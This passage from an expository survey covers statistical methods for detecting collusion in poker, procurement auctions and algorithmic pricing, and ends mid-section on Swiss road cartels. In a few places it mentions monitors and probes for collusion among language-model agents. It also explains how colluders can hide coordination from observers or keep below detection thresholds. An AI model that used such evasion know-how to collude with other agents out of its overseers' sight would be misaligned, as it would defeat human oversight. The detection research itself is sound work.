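Exchangeability is useful in games where players move in turn. In poker, an honest player's move ought to depend on the moves before it, since a raise suggests a strong hand and makes others more likely to fold. If the investigator doesn't condition on earlier moves, nearly every pair of players will look connected. But if he conditions on Ann having just raised, her move no longer varies, so its mutual information with Ben's reply is zero. Conditioning therefore also removes the dependence created by partners who always raise after each other.

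Instead, he can check whether Ben raises more often after Ann raises than after Cara does, when Ben holds the same cards in the same position and faces the same bets. A colluder's response depends on who raised, but an honest player's can too, because a raise from a reckless player is weaker evidence of a good hand than one from a cautious player. The comparison therefore has to account for each opponent's habits. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) uses a related assumption to detect collusion among language-model agents, treating honest agents as exchangeable when comparing their internal activity.

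### Coordination that the victim cannot break

Bavly and Peretz explain that in games with simultaneous moves, if two players choose their strategies separately and share only the public history, their next moves are independent given that full history. Any remaining dependence must come from another source, such as a private message or a plan agreed before the game. An operator may have the complete history, but he cannot apply this result directly because long histories almost never repeat. He has to summarise them, and a poor summary can make honest players look dependent.

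An outsider at the table usually knows less than the operator. If she misses some moves that the partners can both see, they can use those moves as a shared secret. In the coordination game from Bavly and Peretz, coordination raises player 3's loss from 1/4 to 1/2. Suppose player 3 learns nothing about every third round. In that round, players 1 and 2 flip separate coins to choose their moves, and each sees what the other did. This gives them two secret bits, one for each of the next two rounds, to decide whether to play (T, L) or (B, R). Player 3's average loss is (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 5/12.

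The partners earn less in the round that creates the secret than in the rounds that use it. *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Gossner and Tomala, 2007) characterises the best balance between earning now and creating signals for later coordination. Its theorem gives the highest average payoff that a team can guarantee in a class of games where players observe each other imperfectly, and therefore an upper limit on how much secret coordination can take from the opponents. *Informationally optimal correlation* (Gossner, Laraki and Tomala, 2009) fully solves the underlying optimisation problem when two players have two moves each.

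The outsider may also see every move but forget the older ones. In *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013), Peretz studies two players who each remember the last m rounds and an observer who remembers the last M. The players choose their strategies independently but want their moves to look to the observer like fresh random draws from a coordinated pattern. When m is large, Peretz gives the exact condition on m, M and the pattern for this to be possible.

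Players can collude by repeating a long random sequence of coordinated moves. Bavly and Peretz explain that players who remember k rounds can produce a sequence about 2k rounds long before it repeats. An observer who remembers fewer than 2k rounds never sees the repetition, so she cannot predict the next move. As a result, according to *Correlation through bounded recall strategies*, the victim's guaranteed payoff in some games is lower than in a single round, even when all players have equally long memories.

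An actual player has one advantage over a passive observer, because she can use her own moves as notes. By playing certain patterns, she can store information about older rounds within the rounds that she still remembers. But the partners see those moves too, and may use them to coordinate better. The main theorem of Bavly and Peretz shows that she can still protect herself if her memory is much longer than theirs. If the partners remember at most k rounds and she remembers m, she can limit the average mutual information that they use against her to

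2 log₂|A| × k/m bits per round

apart from an error that vanishes as all the memories grow. |A| is the number of possible combinations of all three players' moves. In the coordination game |A| is 8, so the limit is 6k/m bits. With a memory 100 times as long as theirs, she faces at most 0.06 bits per round and can hold her loss to about 0.32. With a memory less than six times as long, the limit exceeds 1 bit and gives her no protection, because two players with two moves each can never share more than 1 bit.

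The theorem extends to any number of players, with total correlation in place of mutual information. For n players, n − 1 replaces the 2 in the formula, and |A| grows because there are more combinations of moves. With four players and two moves each, the limit is 12k/m bits. The victim therefore needs a longer memory for the same protection against a larger group.

These theorems concern what a victim can do about coordination, and do not imply that it is hidden from an investigator. A victim of Peretz's players may know that they always choose (T, L) or (B, R) and still be unable to predict which comes next. An operator who counts how often each pair of moves occurs will find the full 1 bit of mutual information.

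To hide from the operator, the partners have to keep the dependence between their moves small, which also limits their profit. Bavly and Peretz use a standard inequality to show that, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, h bits of mutual information lower the victim's guaranteed payoff by at most √(2h ln 2). For 0.01 bits, this limit is 0.12. The actual effect in the coordination game is smaller, raising player 3's loss from 0.25 to about 0.28 per round. An operator who tests only this pair at a 5% false-alarm rate would need almost 600 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting the dependence, by which time the partners would have taken about 17 extra points from player 3.

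## Can collusion be inferred from moves that do not serve the player who makes them?

Helping a partner often reduces a player's own winnings, as it did for the colluder in the first seat in Mazrooei and colleagues' poker experiment. A player who cares only about his own winnings has no reason to keep doing so, so an investigator can look for players who persistently pass up profit and check whether the same partner gains each time.

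The usual measure of passed-up profit is regret, which is the most a player could have earned by playing differently, given what the others did, minus what she actually earned. Suppose two firms bid for 100 road contracts and the lowest bid wins. Firm A bids 110 every time, and Firm B wins every time at 100. If each job would cost A 90, then A could have bid 99 and earned 9 per contract, so its regret is 900. If each job would cost A 105, any winning bid would have lost money, so its regret is zero. An investigator who sees only the bids can't tell these cases apart.

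B's bids are easier to judge. B could have bid 109 and still won, which would have earned it 9 more per contract whatever its costs were. B may not have known in the first few auctions that A would bid so high, but an honest firm should have noticed after several dozen. The buyer loses in either case if A could have done the work for less than 100.

### Phony bids

Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, found a way to recognise bids like A's without knowing each firm's exact costs. They studied the highway contracts mentioned earlier, for which a ring submitted one serious bid and several phony ones.

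Porter and Zona looked at the order of the bids. Suppose three losing firms are 10, 30 and 60 miles from the job. If all three wanted to win, the nearest firm should usually have the lowest of the three bids, because it has the least distance to cover. If the bids are phony, the firms don't need to calculate them carefully, and the order may be unrelated to distance. In the highway data, measures of cost were related to the bids of firms outside the ring and to the order of those bids, but not to the order of the ring's higher bids.

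This comparison works only if some firms in the same market bid honestly. Porter and Zona write that they could detect the collusion because only some of the firms took part in it. The comparison also works only if the colluders are careless. If each losing member works out an honest bid and adds 10%, the order of the phony bids will follow costs, just as the order of honest bids does.

Some rings take turns winning instead. A firm that keeps losing after a win is then hard to judge, because it may be too busy with the last job to bid low on the next. *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by focusing on auctions where the winning and losing bids nearly tie. When honest firms nearly tie, either could have won, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be about equally busy on average. If the narrow losers are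 usually the firms that won last time, a difference in costs is a poor explanation.

### Bids that no honest beliefs explain

*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) starts from behaviour like B's in the example. Chassang and his colleagues noticed that very few losing bids in Japanese public works auctions were just above the winning bid, so a winner could have asked for slightly more at almost no risk.

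To make this exact, let D(0) be the share of auctions that a firm wins, and D(ρ) the share it would have won if all its bids had been higher by a fraction ρ. If the firm bids in its own interest, then

(1 + ρ) D(ρ) ≤ D(0).

Suppose a firm wins 20 auctions out of 100. If it had bid 1% more, it should have lost at least one of those 20. If it would have won all 20 anyway, it gave away 1% of its price each time. The investigator doesn't need to know the firm's costs to see this. If the higher bid did lose a contract, the firm would also avoid the cost of the work, which makes bidding higher more attractive.

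One missed opportunity is weak evidence of collusion, because a firm has to bid before it sees the other bids and may have had private reasons to expect a close rival. But all bids become public after each auction, and a firm that learns from them should be right on average about its chances of winning. Over many auctions, the investigator can therefore use the actual results in place of the firm's beliefs, even without knowing what the firm knew when it made each bid.

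He must choose the auctions by something the firm knew before it bid, such as the type of work or the size of its own bid. If he looked only at auctions the firm won, it would always seem to have bid too low.

The 2021 version of the paper uses about 7,100 city auctions from 2004 to 2018 and about 78,000 national auctions from 2001 to 2006. Besides the gap above the winning bid, it reports that many losing bids were within a few percent of the winner's, so a firm that cut all its bids by 2% would have won about four times as often. Unless margins were very thin, the losers were passing up profit too.

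The two patterns are more informative together because a firm would need high costs to explain why it did not cut its bid and low costs to explain why it did not raise it, and both cannot be true of the same bid. In the city of Tsuchiura before October 2009, a firm won 22.6% of its auctions on average, and would have won 66.2% if it had bid 2% less. By these averages, the cut pays unless the work costs more than about 97% of the bid, so a firm could explain its failure to cut by claiming high costs. But a firm with such a thin margin loses little when it fails to win a contract, which gives it more reason to raise its bids, and in Tsuchiura a small increase would have lost it almost no contracts.

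Chassang and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the share of bids that could be honest, with 95% confidence:

| Changes considered in Tsuchiura | Largest share of bids that could be honest |
|---|---|
| Raise bids by 0.08% | 87% |
| The same, and undercut tied bids | 86% |
| The same, and cut bids by 2% | 40% |

The last figure is based on the assumption that honest firms bid at least 2.5% above their costs. This seems reasonable, since earlier studies estimated the cost of preparing a bid at 2.2% to 3.9% of the engineer's estimate, and a firm would be unlikely to spend that much for a smaller margin. But some estimates of markups in American highway auctions are as low as 0.1%.

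Of the 30 most active firms in each dataset, the test flagged 18 in the city data and 24 in the national data for having some bids that could not be explained as honest. If all the firms were honest, the test would flag one or two in each group by chance. Even for the firm with the lowest possible share of honest bids, up to 71% could have been honest.

Other evidence suggests that these firms colluded, though they may not have. The Japanese competition authority accused four groups of firms of rigging bids in the national auctions. In three of the groups, the gap above the winning bid disappeared once the investigation began. It remained in the fourth group, the makers of pre-stressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for a while. In the city data, the share of bids that could have been honest was also lower among high bids, as one would expect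 if collusion raises prices.

Ordinary mistakes don't explain the gap well, because random errors would fill it in. Rounding is also an unlikely cause, since the gap shrinks at low prices. However, the test assumes that winning a contract today doesn't change a firm's future costs, which is wrong if the work ties up its machines or teaches it something useful. Chassang and colleagues reply that a busy firm has even more reason to raise its bids, and a firm that wants experience has even more reason to cut them.

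The test has two advantages over the earlier ones. It doesn't require honest firms for comparison, so it can detect a cartel that includes every firm. It also allows firms' costs and information to be related in any way, whereas Bajari and Ye assume that each firm privately knows its own costs. However, it misses any collusion that could be explained by a belief that an honest firm might hold.

### Does play fit an equilibrium?

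A more ambitious approach is to model the whole game and check whether the players' moves fit an equilibrium. Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, do this for two sellers who set prices. They argue that earlier methods raise too many false alarms because those methods assume honest players are in perfect equilibrium. In their model, honest sellers are usually close to equilibrium but occasionally far from it.

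The investigator sees the prices and any public events that affect demand, but not how demand responds to them. He proceeds as follows:

1. Assume a form for each seller's demand, such as a straight-line response to both prices.
2. Find the version of this demand that brings the observed prices as close to equilibrium as possible.
3. For each round, calculate the remaining gap, which is roughly how much the sellers could still have gained by changing their prices.
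4. Fit an exponential distribution to the gaps. In such a distribution, small gaps are common and large ones rare.
5. Compare the share of gaps below each size with the share that the fitted distribution predicts. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, reject the hypothesis of honest play.

The last step is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, with thresholds adjusted because the investigator estimated the average gap from the same data. Hespanhol and Aswani tried it on simulated sellers who either competed or maximised their joint revenue. These are some of the largest differences they found:

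| Rounds | Threshold | Competing sellers | Colluding sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.317 | 0.261 |
| 20 | 0.234 | 0.206 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.150 | 0.089 | 0.301 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.335 |

The test cleared the competing sellers at every sample size and caught the colluding ones with 20 or more rounds. But each result comes from a single simulation, so the results don't establish a false-alarm rate. The simulated competing sellers also made exactly the kind of errors that the test assumes.

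A more basic weakness is that the test depends on the shape of the gaps' distribution, not on their size. The honest sellers' gaps averaged about 0.05, while the estimates for the colluding sellers averaged between 3 and 9. An investigator who knew how large honest sellers' gaps usually are would hardly need the test. Without that knowledge, he would clear colluders whose gaps followed an exponential distribution, however large the gaps were, and flag honest sellers whose errors followed some other pattern. Hespanhol and Aswani stress that a rejection is not proof of collusion.

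### Auditing a pricing program

When a program sets the prices, a regulator can require it to keep the records that an audit needs. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose that every seller's program must show low regret. They regard a seller as honest if she comes close to the best response to her market, whatever the other sellers do. Honest sellers' prices may still move together. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays because each sees that demand is higher.

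The choice of regret measure turns out to matter a great deal. External regret compares a seller's earnings with those from the best single price. Calibrated regret takes each price she used and checks whether another price would have done better on those same occasions. If p_t is her price in round t and u_t her profit, calibrated regret over T rounds is

max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

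where σ is any rule that replaces each price with another, or leaves it alone.

Hartline and colleagues give an example in which external regret misses collusion. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys whichever leaves him better off, if either does. With fixed prices, the competitive outcome is about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose that Seller 2 charges 0.66 instead. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. She charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which leaves Seller 2 a share of the better customers. The figures below follow from this set-up:

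| Seller 1's prices | Her average profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.66 | 0.178 |
| Best single price, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.191 |

She has no external regret, because no single price, charged every time, would have earned her more. But whenever she charged 0.66, she would have earned more by charging 0.60. Her special knowledge of the buyers earned her enough extra profit to hide what she gave up for Seller 2.

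Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that external regret can fail as a test for collusion even when nobody has special knowledge. In their example, one seller uses a common type of learning program, and the other manipulates it into keeping prices high much of the time. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, and their external regret shrinks towards zero.

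To calculate either kind of regret, the auditor has to know how much the seller would have sold at prices she didn't charge. In the 2024 proposal, the program picks its price at random each round, with some chance of each possible price, and records the probabilities. If a price with a 2% chance comes up and the buyer accepts, the auditor counts this as 50 sales at that price. He counts zero sales at that price in every round with a different price. These estimates are right on average but very noisy.

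The noise makes the audit slow. Suppose there are ten possible prices, the least likely price has a 1% chance of being chosen in each round, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that regret is below a tenth of the highest price. By the formula in the 2024 paper, a seller would need at least about 1.7 billion rounds to pass, even with an estimated regret of zero. A large advertising exchange might produce that many sales, but a hotel would not. Hartline and colleagues list developing a test that needs less data as a goal for future work.

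The 2025 version no longer requires the program to try every price. For prices the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the sales consistent with the records that would make the seller's regret highest. A seller with a good reason to avoid certain prices can now pass if her regret is low even under this assumption.

Neither version solves the problem of unknown costs. The auditor knows only a range for the seller's cost, and he uses the cost in that range that makes her look best. Hartline and colleagues tested this on programs that had learned to keep prices above the competitive level. With a narrow and accurate range, the audit found high regret. When the range extended far above the true cost, it found low regret and the programs passed. The researchers suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market. This requires some of the expert judgement that an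 automatic audit was meant to avoid.

### When a sacrifice pays off later

All these methods measure a move by its immediate payoff. But in a repeated game, a player may give something up now because he fears what the others will do later.

Suppose that A and B each have costs of 90 and take turns winning contracts at 100, so each earns an average of 5 per contract. If A undercuts B by 1 when it is B's turn, A gains 9 immediately. If B responds by bidding 91 from then on, and A has to match that price, each firm earns only about 0.5 per contract. Over the next ten contracts, A would give up about 45 to gain 9. A therefore acts in its own interest when it lets B win, even though its regret is 9 for each of those contracts. The usual measure of regret assumes that B's later bids would have stayed the same.

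An investigator could instead use policy regret, which takes the others' reactions into account, but A would then have no regret to serve as evidence. Hartline and colleagues reject this option for pricing programs because a theorem by Benoit and Krishna implies that, if a pricing game lasts long enough, every stable collusive outcome is close to some equilibrium of the repeated game. An investigator who accepted all such equilibria as honest would clear almost any well-run cartel.

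That rule is sensible for markets, where the law expects firms to compete, but it suits other games less well. In a shooter game, an honest player may leave a strong neighbour alone because a fight would ruin them both. If she had clear shots at him, her regret is high, even though the two may never have agreed on anything.

Researchers have therefore also looked for the threat of punishment. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues trained programs to set prices in a repeated market, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. If the other program responds with low prices for a while and both then return to the old level, they have learned to punish. According to Hartline and colleagues, the programs learned to reach and sustain high prices although they were told only to maximise their own profits. In 2021, Klein found a similar pattern of reward and punishment among sellers who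 took turns setting prices.

Later researchers have disputed how general this is. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the same learning method in 2022 and concluded that the simulations were not enough evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude. In 2023, Abada and Lambin showed that prices can look collusive because the programs explored too few alternatives. The disagreement has continued into 2026, with *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* on one side and Nisan and Zerah's proof on the other.

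Forcing one seller to cut its price can help tell these explanations apart. Programs that charge too much because they explored too little have high regret, but there is no reason to expect them to punish a rival's price cut and then return to the old price. An honest seller also lowers her price when a rival does, so the suspicious sign is a price below her best response, followed by a return to the old level. An investigator can run this experiment on programs that he can copy and restart. With human players, he has to wait for someone to break the agreement, which an effective threat of punishment prevents.

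A rule change can sometimes take the place of an experiment. Chassang and Ortner (2019), in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, study what happens when a buyer refuses bids below a minimum price. If the bidders are colluding, the minimum may lower the winning bids, whereas one would ordinarily expect it to raise them or have no effect. A cartel punishes disloyal members by underbidding them, and the minimum limits how low it can bid, so members are more likely to break the agreement. Chassang and Ortner found this pattern in Japanese procurement data. An operator of an online game could look for a similar effect whenever an update makes retaliation harder.

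### Bad players, free favours and careful colluders

Unskilled players often pass up profit, so a player who does this isn't necessarily colluding. For pricing programs, Hartline and colleagues argue that a regulator may forbid bad algorithms without proving collusion, because good ones exist and any seller can use one. This argument doesn't apply to people, since most of a poker site's customers play badly and the site can't ban them for it. The same difficulty arises when the audit method Colosseum applies regret to language-model agents, which may also play badly without colluding.

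Looking at who benefits from a player's mistakes can help distinguish collusion from lack of skill. Suppose a player in a three-player poker game passes up 90 chips over an evening. If his mistakes are random, the other two players should each gain roughly half over time. If almost all the chips go to one of them, night after night and in different seats, lack of skill is a less convincing explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because habits can also favour one neighbour, as they did for the accidental colluders in the poker experiment.

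A player can sometimes help another without lowering their own expected payoff, and regret does not detect this kind of help. Ben's bluffs in the four-card poker game help Cara and hurt Ann, but his regret is zero at every bluffing rate that the equilibria allow. A player who can no longer win but can still decide who does also has zero regret, whoever they choose. A group can therefore choose the equilibrium that suits it and still pass any test of whether its play is an equilibrium.

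Colluders who coordinate their moves may not have to sacrifice anything. When players 1 and 2 coordinate in the game from Bavly and Peretz, player 1 picks T only when his partner picks L, and switching to B would earn him nothing. The same holds for every other move the two make, so both have zero calibrated regret. An auditor who allows prices to move together, as the hotel example requires, has to allow this as well. Measuring the mutual information between the two players' moves would still expose them.

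When a favour does hurt the player who does it, careful colluders can try to stay below the limit. They can act as if their costs were higher than they are, but this is harder to keep up if the costs stay the same. If A claims costs of 99 to explain why it let B win at 100, it can't later win a similar contract at 95 without contradicting itself. Japanese cartels could fill the suspicious gap by placing some losing bids just above the winner's, but those losers would then pass up even more profit by not bidding slightly less. Chassang and colleagues report proving in a companion paper that tests every honest firm can pass always leave cartels worse off, even cartels that adapt to the tests.

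Despite that result, the tests can still miss some cartels. Suppose an auditor tolerates an average regret of 1 per contract, to allow for honest mistakes. A could then hand B 11 of the 100 contracts, at a cost of 9 each, and still pass if it bid perfectly on the rest. A lower limit would leave less room for favours, but it would also flag more firms that are honest but bad at bidding.

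## How can a colluding group of unknown size be found?

Most of the tests so far start with a suspect or pair already picked. An investigator who doesn't know who is colluding, or how many players are involved, has to consider every possible group, and some honest groups will look suspicious by chance.

A game with n players has 2^n possible sets of players, because each player is either in a set or not. Removing the empty set and the n sets with a single player leaves 2^n − n − 1 possible colluding groups, which is 4 for three players, 57 for six and 1,013 for ten. This count includes the group of all players, which the investigator can drop if the victims could only be players outside the group.

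Testing all 1,013 groups of two or more players in an honest ten-player game, each at a false-alarm rate of 1%, produces about ten false flags on average. These flags tend to cluster because the groups overlap. Each player belongs to 511 groups, so one honest player with odd habits can make hundreds of them look suspicious.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 1% by the number of groups, which keeps the chance of any false flag in the game at or below 1%. Flagging a group then requires stronger evidence. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, a test of a single group at 1% flags scores more than 2.3 standard deviations above the honest average. With 1,013 groups, the threshold rises to 4.3. Since the signal typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds, an investigator who doesn't know who the colluders are needs only about 3.4 times as many rounds as one who does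 for an even chance of catching them.

The problem is much worse on a large platform. With 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs, and a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 5 million of them. Even if 500 pairs collude and the test catches them all, only one flag in 10,000 is correct. An operator who wants about nine in ten flags to be correct can accept only about 50 false ones, which means a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million. Under a normal distribution, that rate requires a threshold 5.6 standard deviations from the average, but nobody can be sure that honest play still follows the distribution that far out.

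It is more practical to test only pairs of accounts that often play together, since two accounts that have hardly ever met can't have gained much from each other. If each of 100,000 accounts regularly meets 200 others, that leaves 10 million pairs, and a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. That is still too many to ban, but a second test on new games could narrow them down.

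### One group, the best group or the average

For a single named group G, the standard test is the likelihood ratio

Λ_G = p_G(X) / p₀(X)

where X is the record, p₀ is its probability under honest play, and p_G is its probability if G colludes. If both models are exactly right, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more collusion.

Take five players with suspicion scores of 2.5, 2.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. Honest scores are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and collusion raises each colluder's score by μ. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, study this model for a group of K members. If their scores add up to x_G, the likelihood ratio is

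Λ_G = exp(μ x_G − Kμ²/2).

With μ = 2, the ratio for the top two players is exp(9.2 − 4), or about 181, so the record is that many times as probable if these two collude as it is if everyone is honest.

When the group and μ are both unknown, the investigator can take the largest ratio over all groups and all values of μ. This is the generalised likelihood ratio. For a given group, the best value of μ is the group's average score, which turns the logarithm of the ratio into (sum of scores)² / (2 × size):

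| Group | Sum of scores | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top two | 4.6 | 5.29 |
| Top three | 4.8 | 3.84 |
| Top four | 4.9 | 3.00 |
| All five | 4.5 | 2.03 |

The group made up of the top two players has the highest ratio, about 198. Dividing by group size keeps the search from adding more and more players. Adding the third player raises the sum by only 0.2 but increases the group's size by half, so the ratio falls.

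Alternatively, the investigator can average the ratios over all the groups. With μ = 2 and equal weights, the average over the 26 possible groups is only about 11, because most groups include players whose scores are evidence against collusion. The average is the better guide to how probable collusion is. If one game in 100 has a colluding group, and each group is equally likely, the odds start at 1 to 99. A ratio of 11 raises them to 1 to 9, a 10% chance of collusion. Using the best-fitting group's ratio of 198 would give odds of 2 to 1, because it ignores the 25 groups that fit the record less well.

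Rose and colleagues suggest giving every possible group equal weight when the investigator has no good estimate of how likely each group is to be colluding. But in a ten-player game, 672 of the 1,013 possible groups have four to six members and only 45 are pairs. If pairs are the most common kind of colluding group, they should get more weight.

The average also works for repeated checks during a game. In honest play, each group's ratio has an average value of 1, so a weighted average of the ratios does too. An alarm at 100 therefore still keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 1%. The largest ratio lacks this guarantee because the maximum of many ratios is above 1 on average. The weighted average seems to keep the strict guarantee, provided the model of honest play is exact and the investigator fixes the weights and collusion models in advance, although Rose and colleagues warn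 that both the average and the maximum lose it.

### Why there is no single best test

Addario-Berry and colleagues explain that the averaged ratio minimizes the sum of the false-alarm rate and the average miss rate if every group is equally likely and μ is known. But a test that is best on average can be poor against a particular group. Statisticians call a test uniformly most powerful if no other test with the same false-alarm rate does better against any of the possibilities. Rose and colleagues know of no such test for an unknown colluding group and think one is unlikely to exist.

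No single test is best for detecting every possible conspiracy among the five players above. The best test for a conspiracy between players 1 and 2 adds their two scores and ignores everyone else, so it cannot also be the best test for players 3 and 4, which ignores players 1 and 2.

The best method also depends on how large the group is and how much collusion raises each member's score. Addario-Berry and colleagues compare two simple tests. One adds up all the players' scores, and the other, called a scan, finds the group with the highest total. When any K of the n players may be colluding, the scan is close to the best possible test if K is much smaller than the square root of n, and the overall sum is close to the best possible if K is larger than the square root of n.

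With 10,000 accounts, the standard deviation of the total score is the square root of 10,000, or 100. If ten colluders each score 4 points above the honest average, on average, they add only 40 to the total, which is too little to detect. But honest play would rarely produce even one score above 4, and about half of the ring's scores would exceed it. If instead 1,000 accounts collude and each gains only 0.3 points, none of them stands out, but together they raise the total by three standard deviations. The total would show that something is wrong but not who is responsible.

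Some colluding groups raise their scores too little for any test to detect them reliably. A bound from Addario-Berry and colleagues implies that if collusion raises each member's score in a pair by less than about 0.76 standard deviations, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 50%, even if the investigator knows which pair to check. For a group of eight, the threshold is about 0.38 standard deviations. Larger groups are easier to detect when each member's score rises by the same amount, so a test designed for groups of all sizes may mostly find the large ones.

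Average miss rates can therefore mislead. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove that when performance is averaged over candidate groups, adding more groups to the list can turn a nearly hopeless detection problem into a nearly perfect one. The original groups remain just as hard to detect, but they now make up only a small share of the list. A developer who reports one average across all group sizes could hide a complete failure to detect colluding pairs.

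### Sorting instead of checking every group

The scan above checked only four of the 26 possible groups. It could skip the rest because, among groups of the same size, the one with the highest scorers always has the largest sum. For example, replacing a player who has 0.1 with one who has 2.1 raises the sum without changing the size. The investigator can sort the players by score once, then check the top two, the top three, and so on. For ten players, this takes nine checks instead of 1,013. For 100,000 accounts, it takes about 100,000 checks, while the number of possible groups has more than 30,000 digits.

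Neill (2012) proves in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* that many commonly used scores allow this shortcut, which he calls linear-time subset scanning. For these scores, the best subset always consists of the top t records in some order of priority (*Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, 2018). The priority need not be the raw score. For example, a player who made 30 suspicious folds where 10 would be normal should rank above one who made 40 where 35 would be normal, because the first player's ratio of actual to normal folds is higher.

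*Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) extends the search to subsets of both records and their attributes, using scores that don't assume a particular distribution. A collusion detector could likewise search simultaneously for suspicious players and the kinds of moves that reveal their collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use sorting in a live monitor for groups of language-model agents. One of their group scores is the difference between the group's average and everyone else's, divided by √(1/group size + 1/number of others). For the five players above, this also selects the top two, who score 2.56 as a group, compared with 1.92 for the top three. Anything that raises all the players' scores equally, such as an unusually aggressive table, doesn't affect the group score, so it can't detect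 collusion by everyone.

### When the evidence is about pairs

Sorting works only if each player has an individual score. Mutual information and the scores from a collusion table are calculated for pairs of players, and a player may look suspicious only when paired with the right partner.

Consider six players:

- A and B have a pair score of 5.
- C, D and E have a score of 4 with each other.
- F plays oddly and has a score of 3 with everyone.
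- All other pairs score 0.

If a group's score is the sum of its pair scores, the best group of three is C, D and E, with 12. An investigator who starts with the strongest pair, A and B, and adds the best third player picks F, who is not colluding, for a total of 11. An investigator who adds up each player's scores and takes the top three also picks F, along with two members of the real trio, for a total of 10.

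In a small game, an investigator can check every group. Twenty players form only about a million groups, which a computer can score quickly. The investigator could also extend Mazrooei and colleagues' Total Impact from pairs to larger groups by adding up the effects of the members' moves on themselves and each other. In a zero-sum game, this sum still equals the harm the group's moves did to outsiders.

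A platform cannot check every group, since there are about 3 × 10^33 ways to choose ten accounts out of 10,000. If it could, a formula from Addario-Berry and colleagues implies that the search could find a ring of ten with a combined error of at most 10%, provided collusion raised each of the ring's 45 pair scores by 2.6 standard deviations. A single pair with that score would not stand out, because roughly 230,000 honest pairs would score at least as high. Although the data contain enough evidence to find the ring, no known fast method does so reliably.

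Addario-Berry and colleagues compare finding a colluding group to the hidden clique problem, in which a computer searches a large random network for a small set of points that are all connected to each other. The known fast methods work only if the size of the set is at least roughly the square root of the number of points in the network, which would be about 100 accounts out of 10,000. Operators therefore have to use shortcuts, such as grouping accounts that share several suspicious partners, and accept that they will miss some rings. Pair scores are also not enough to find a group like the exclusive-or trio, in which no two players' moves are related.

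### Setting the alarm by shuffling

Dividing the false-alarm rate by the number of groups is usually stricter than necessary, because overlapping groups tend to raise false alarms together. A permutation test takes the overlap into account. It works as follows:

1. Score every group in the real record and keep only the largest score.
2. Shuffle the record in a way that breaks any coordination but keeps each player's own habits. In Rock Paper Scissors, for example, reorder each player's moves separately.
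3. Run the same search on the shuffled record and keep its largest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled results.
5. Raise an alarm if the real result is among the ten highest of the 1,000.

If the players are honest and the shuffle is fair, the real result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so the false-alarm rate is 1%. This rate stays the same however many groups the search covers, because each shuffled record goes through the same search. The investigator must shuffle only among rounds in which honest players would have behaved alike, so that shared reactions to public events aren't mistaken for collusion.

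Addario-Berry and colleagues mention a related test for scores that are equally likely to be positive or negative in honest play. It flips the signs at random instead of shuffling. Of the 32 possible sign combinations for the five scores above, 8 give a largest score of 5.29, those in which 2.5 and 2.1 are both positive. By this test, an honest table would produce such a result 25% of the time. If honest scores are assumed to follow a normal distribution, the probability is at most about 1.5%, so most of the apparent evidence comes from that assumption. With only five numbers, the sign test cannot give a probability below 1/32, or about 3%, so the investigator needs separate scores from many rounds.

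Mohsin and Rahman instead set the threshold by running the search on games known to be honest and choosing a value that few of them exceed. Their formula needs at least 99 honest games for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. The new games must also resemble the old ones, whereas a permutation test uses the suspicious game itself as its baseline.

An investigator can also combine evidence from several evenings. Rose and colleagues describe a way to do this without raising the overall false-alarm rate. One version converts each evening's result p, the probability of such a high score in honest play, into 1/(2√p) and multiplies the values together. A result of 1% becomes 5, so three such evenings give 125, which is above an alarm threshold of 100. If the third evening's result is an unremarkable 50%, the product falls to about 18. Each evening's test must use new games.

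Even when the scan correctly detects collusion, it can accuse honest players. Suppose the players who scored 2.5 and 2.1 are colluding and the other three are honest. The scan will include a third player if his score is above about 1.03, because the group of three then scores higher than the group of two. Each honest player has a 15% chance of scoring that high, so the chance that the scan accuses at least one of them is about 39%. Before banning anyone, the operator should therefore check whether the evidence against each member holds up in games that the search didn't use.

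### Cartels that include only some bidders

Road construction in Switzerland provides a real-world test of searching through subgroups. When a cartel fixes bids, its bids tend to be close together, but bids from honest outsiders can hide this pattern. If four cartel members bid 100, 103, 104 and 105, the standard deviation is 2.1% of the average. If two outsiders also bid 90 and 120, it rises to 9.3%, which is typical of honest competition.

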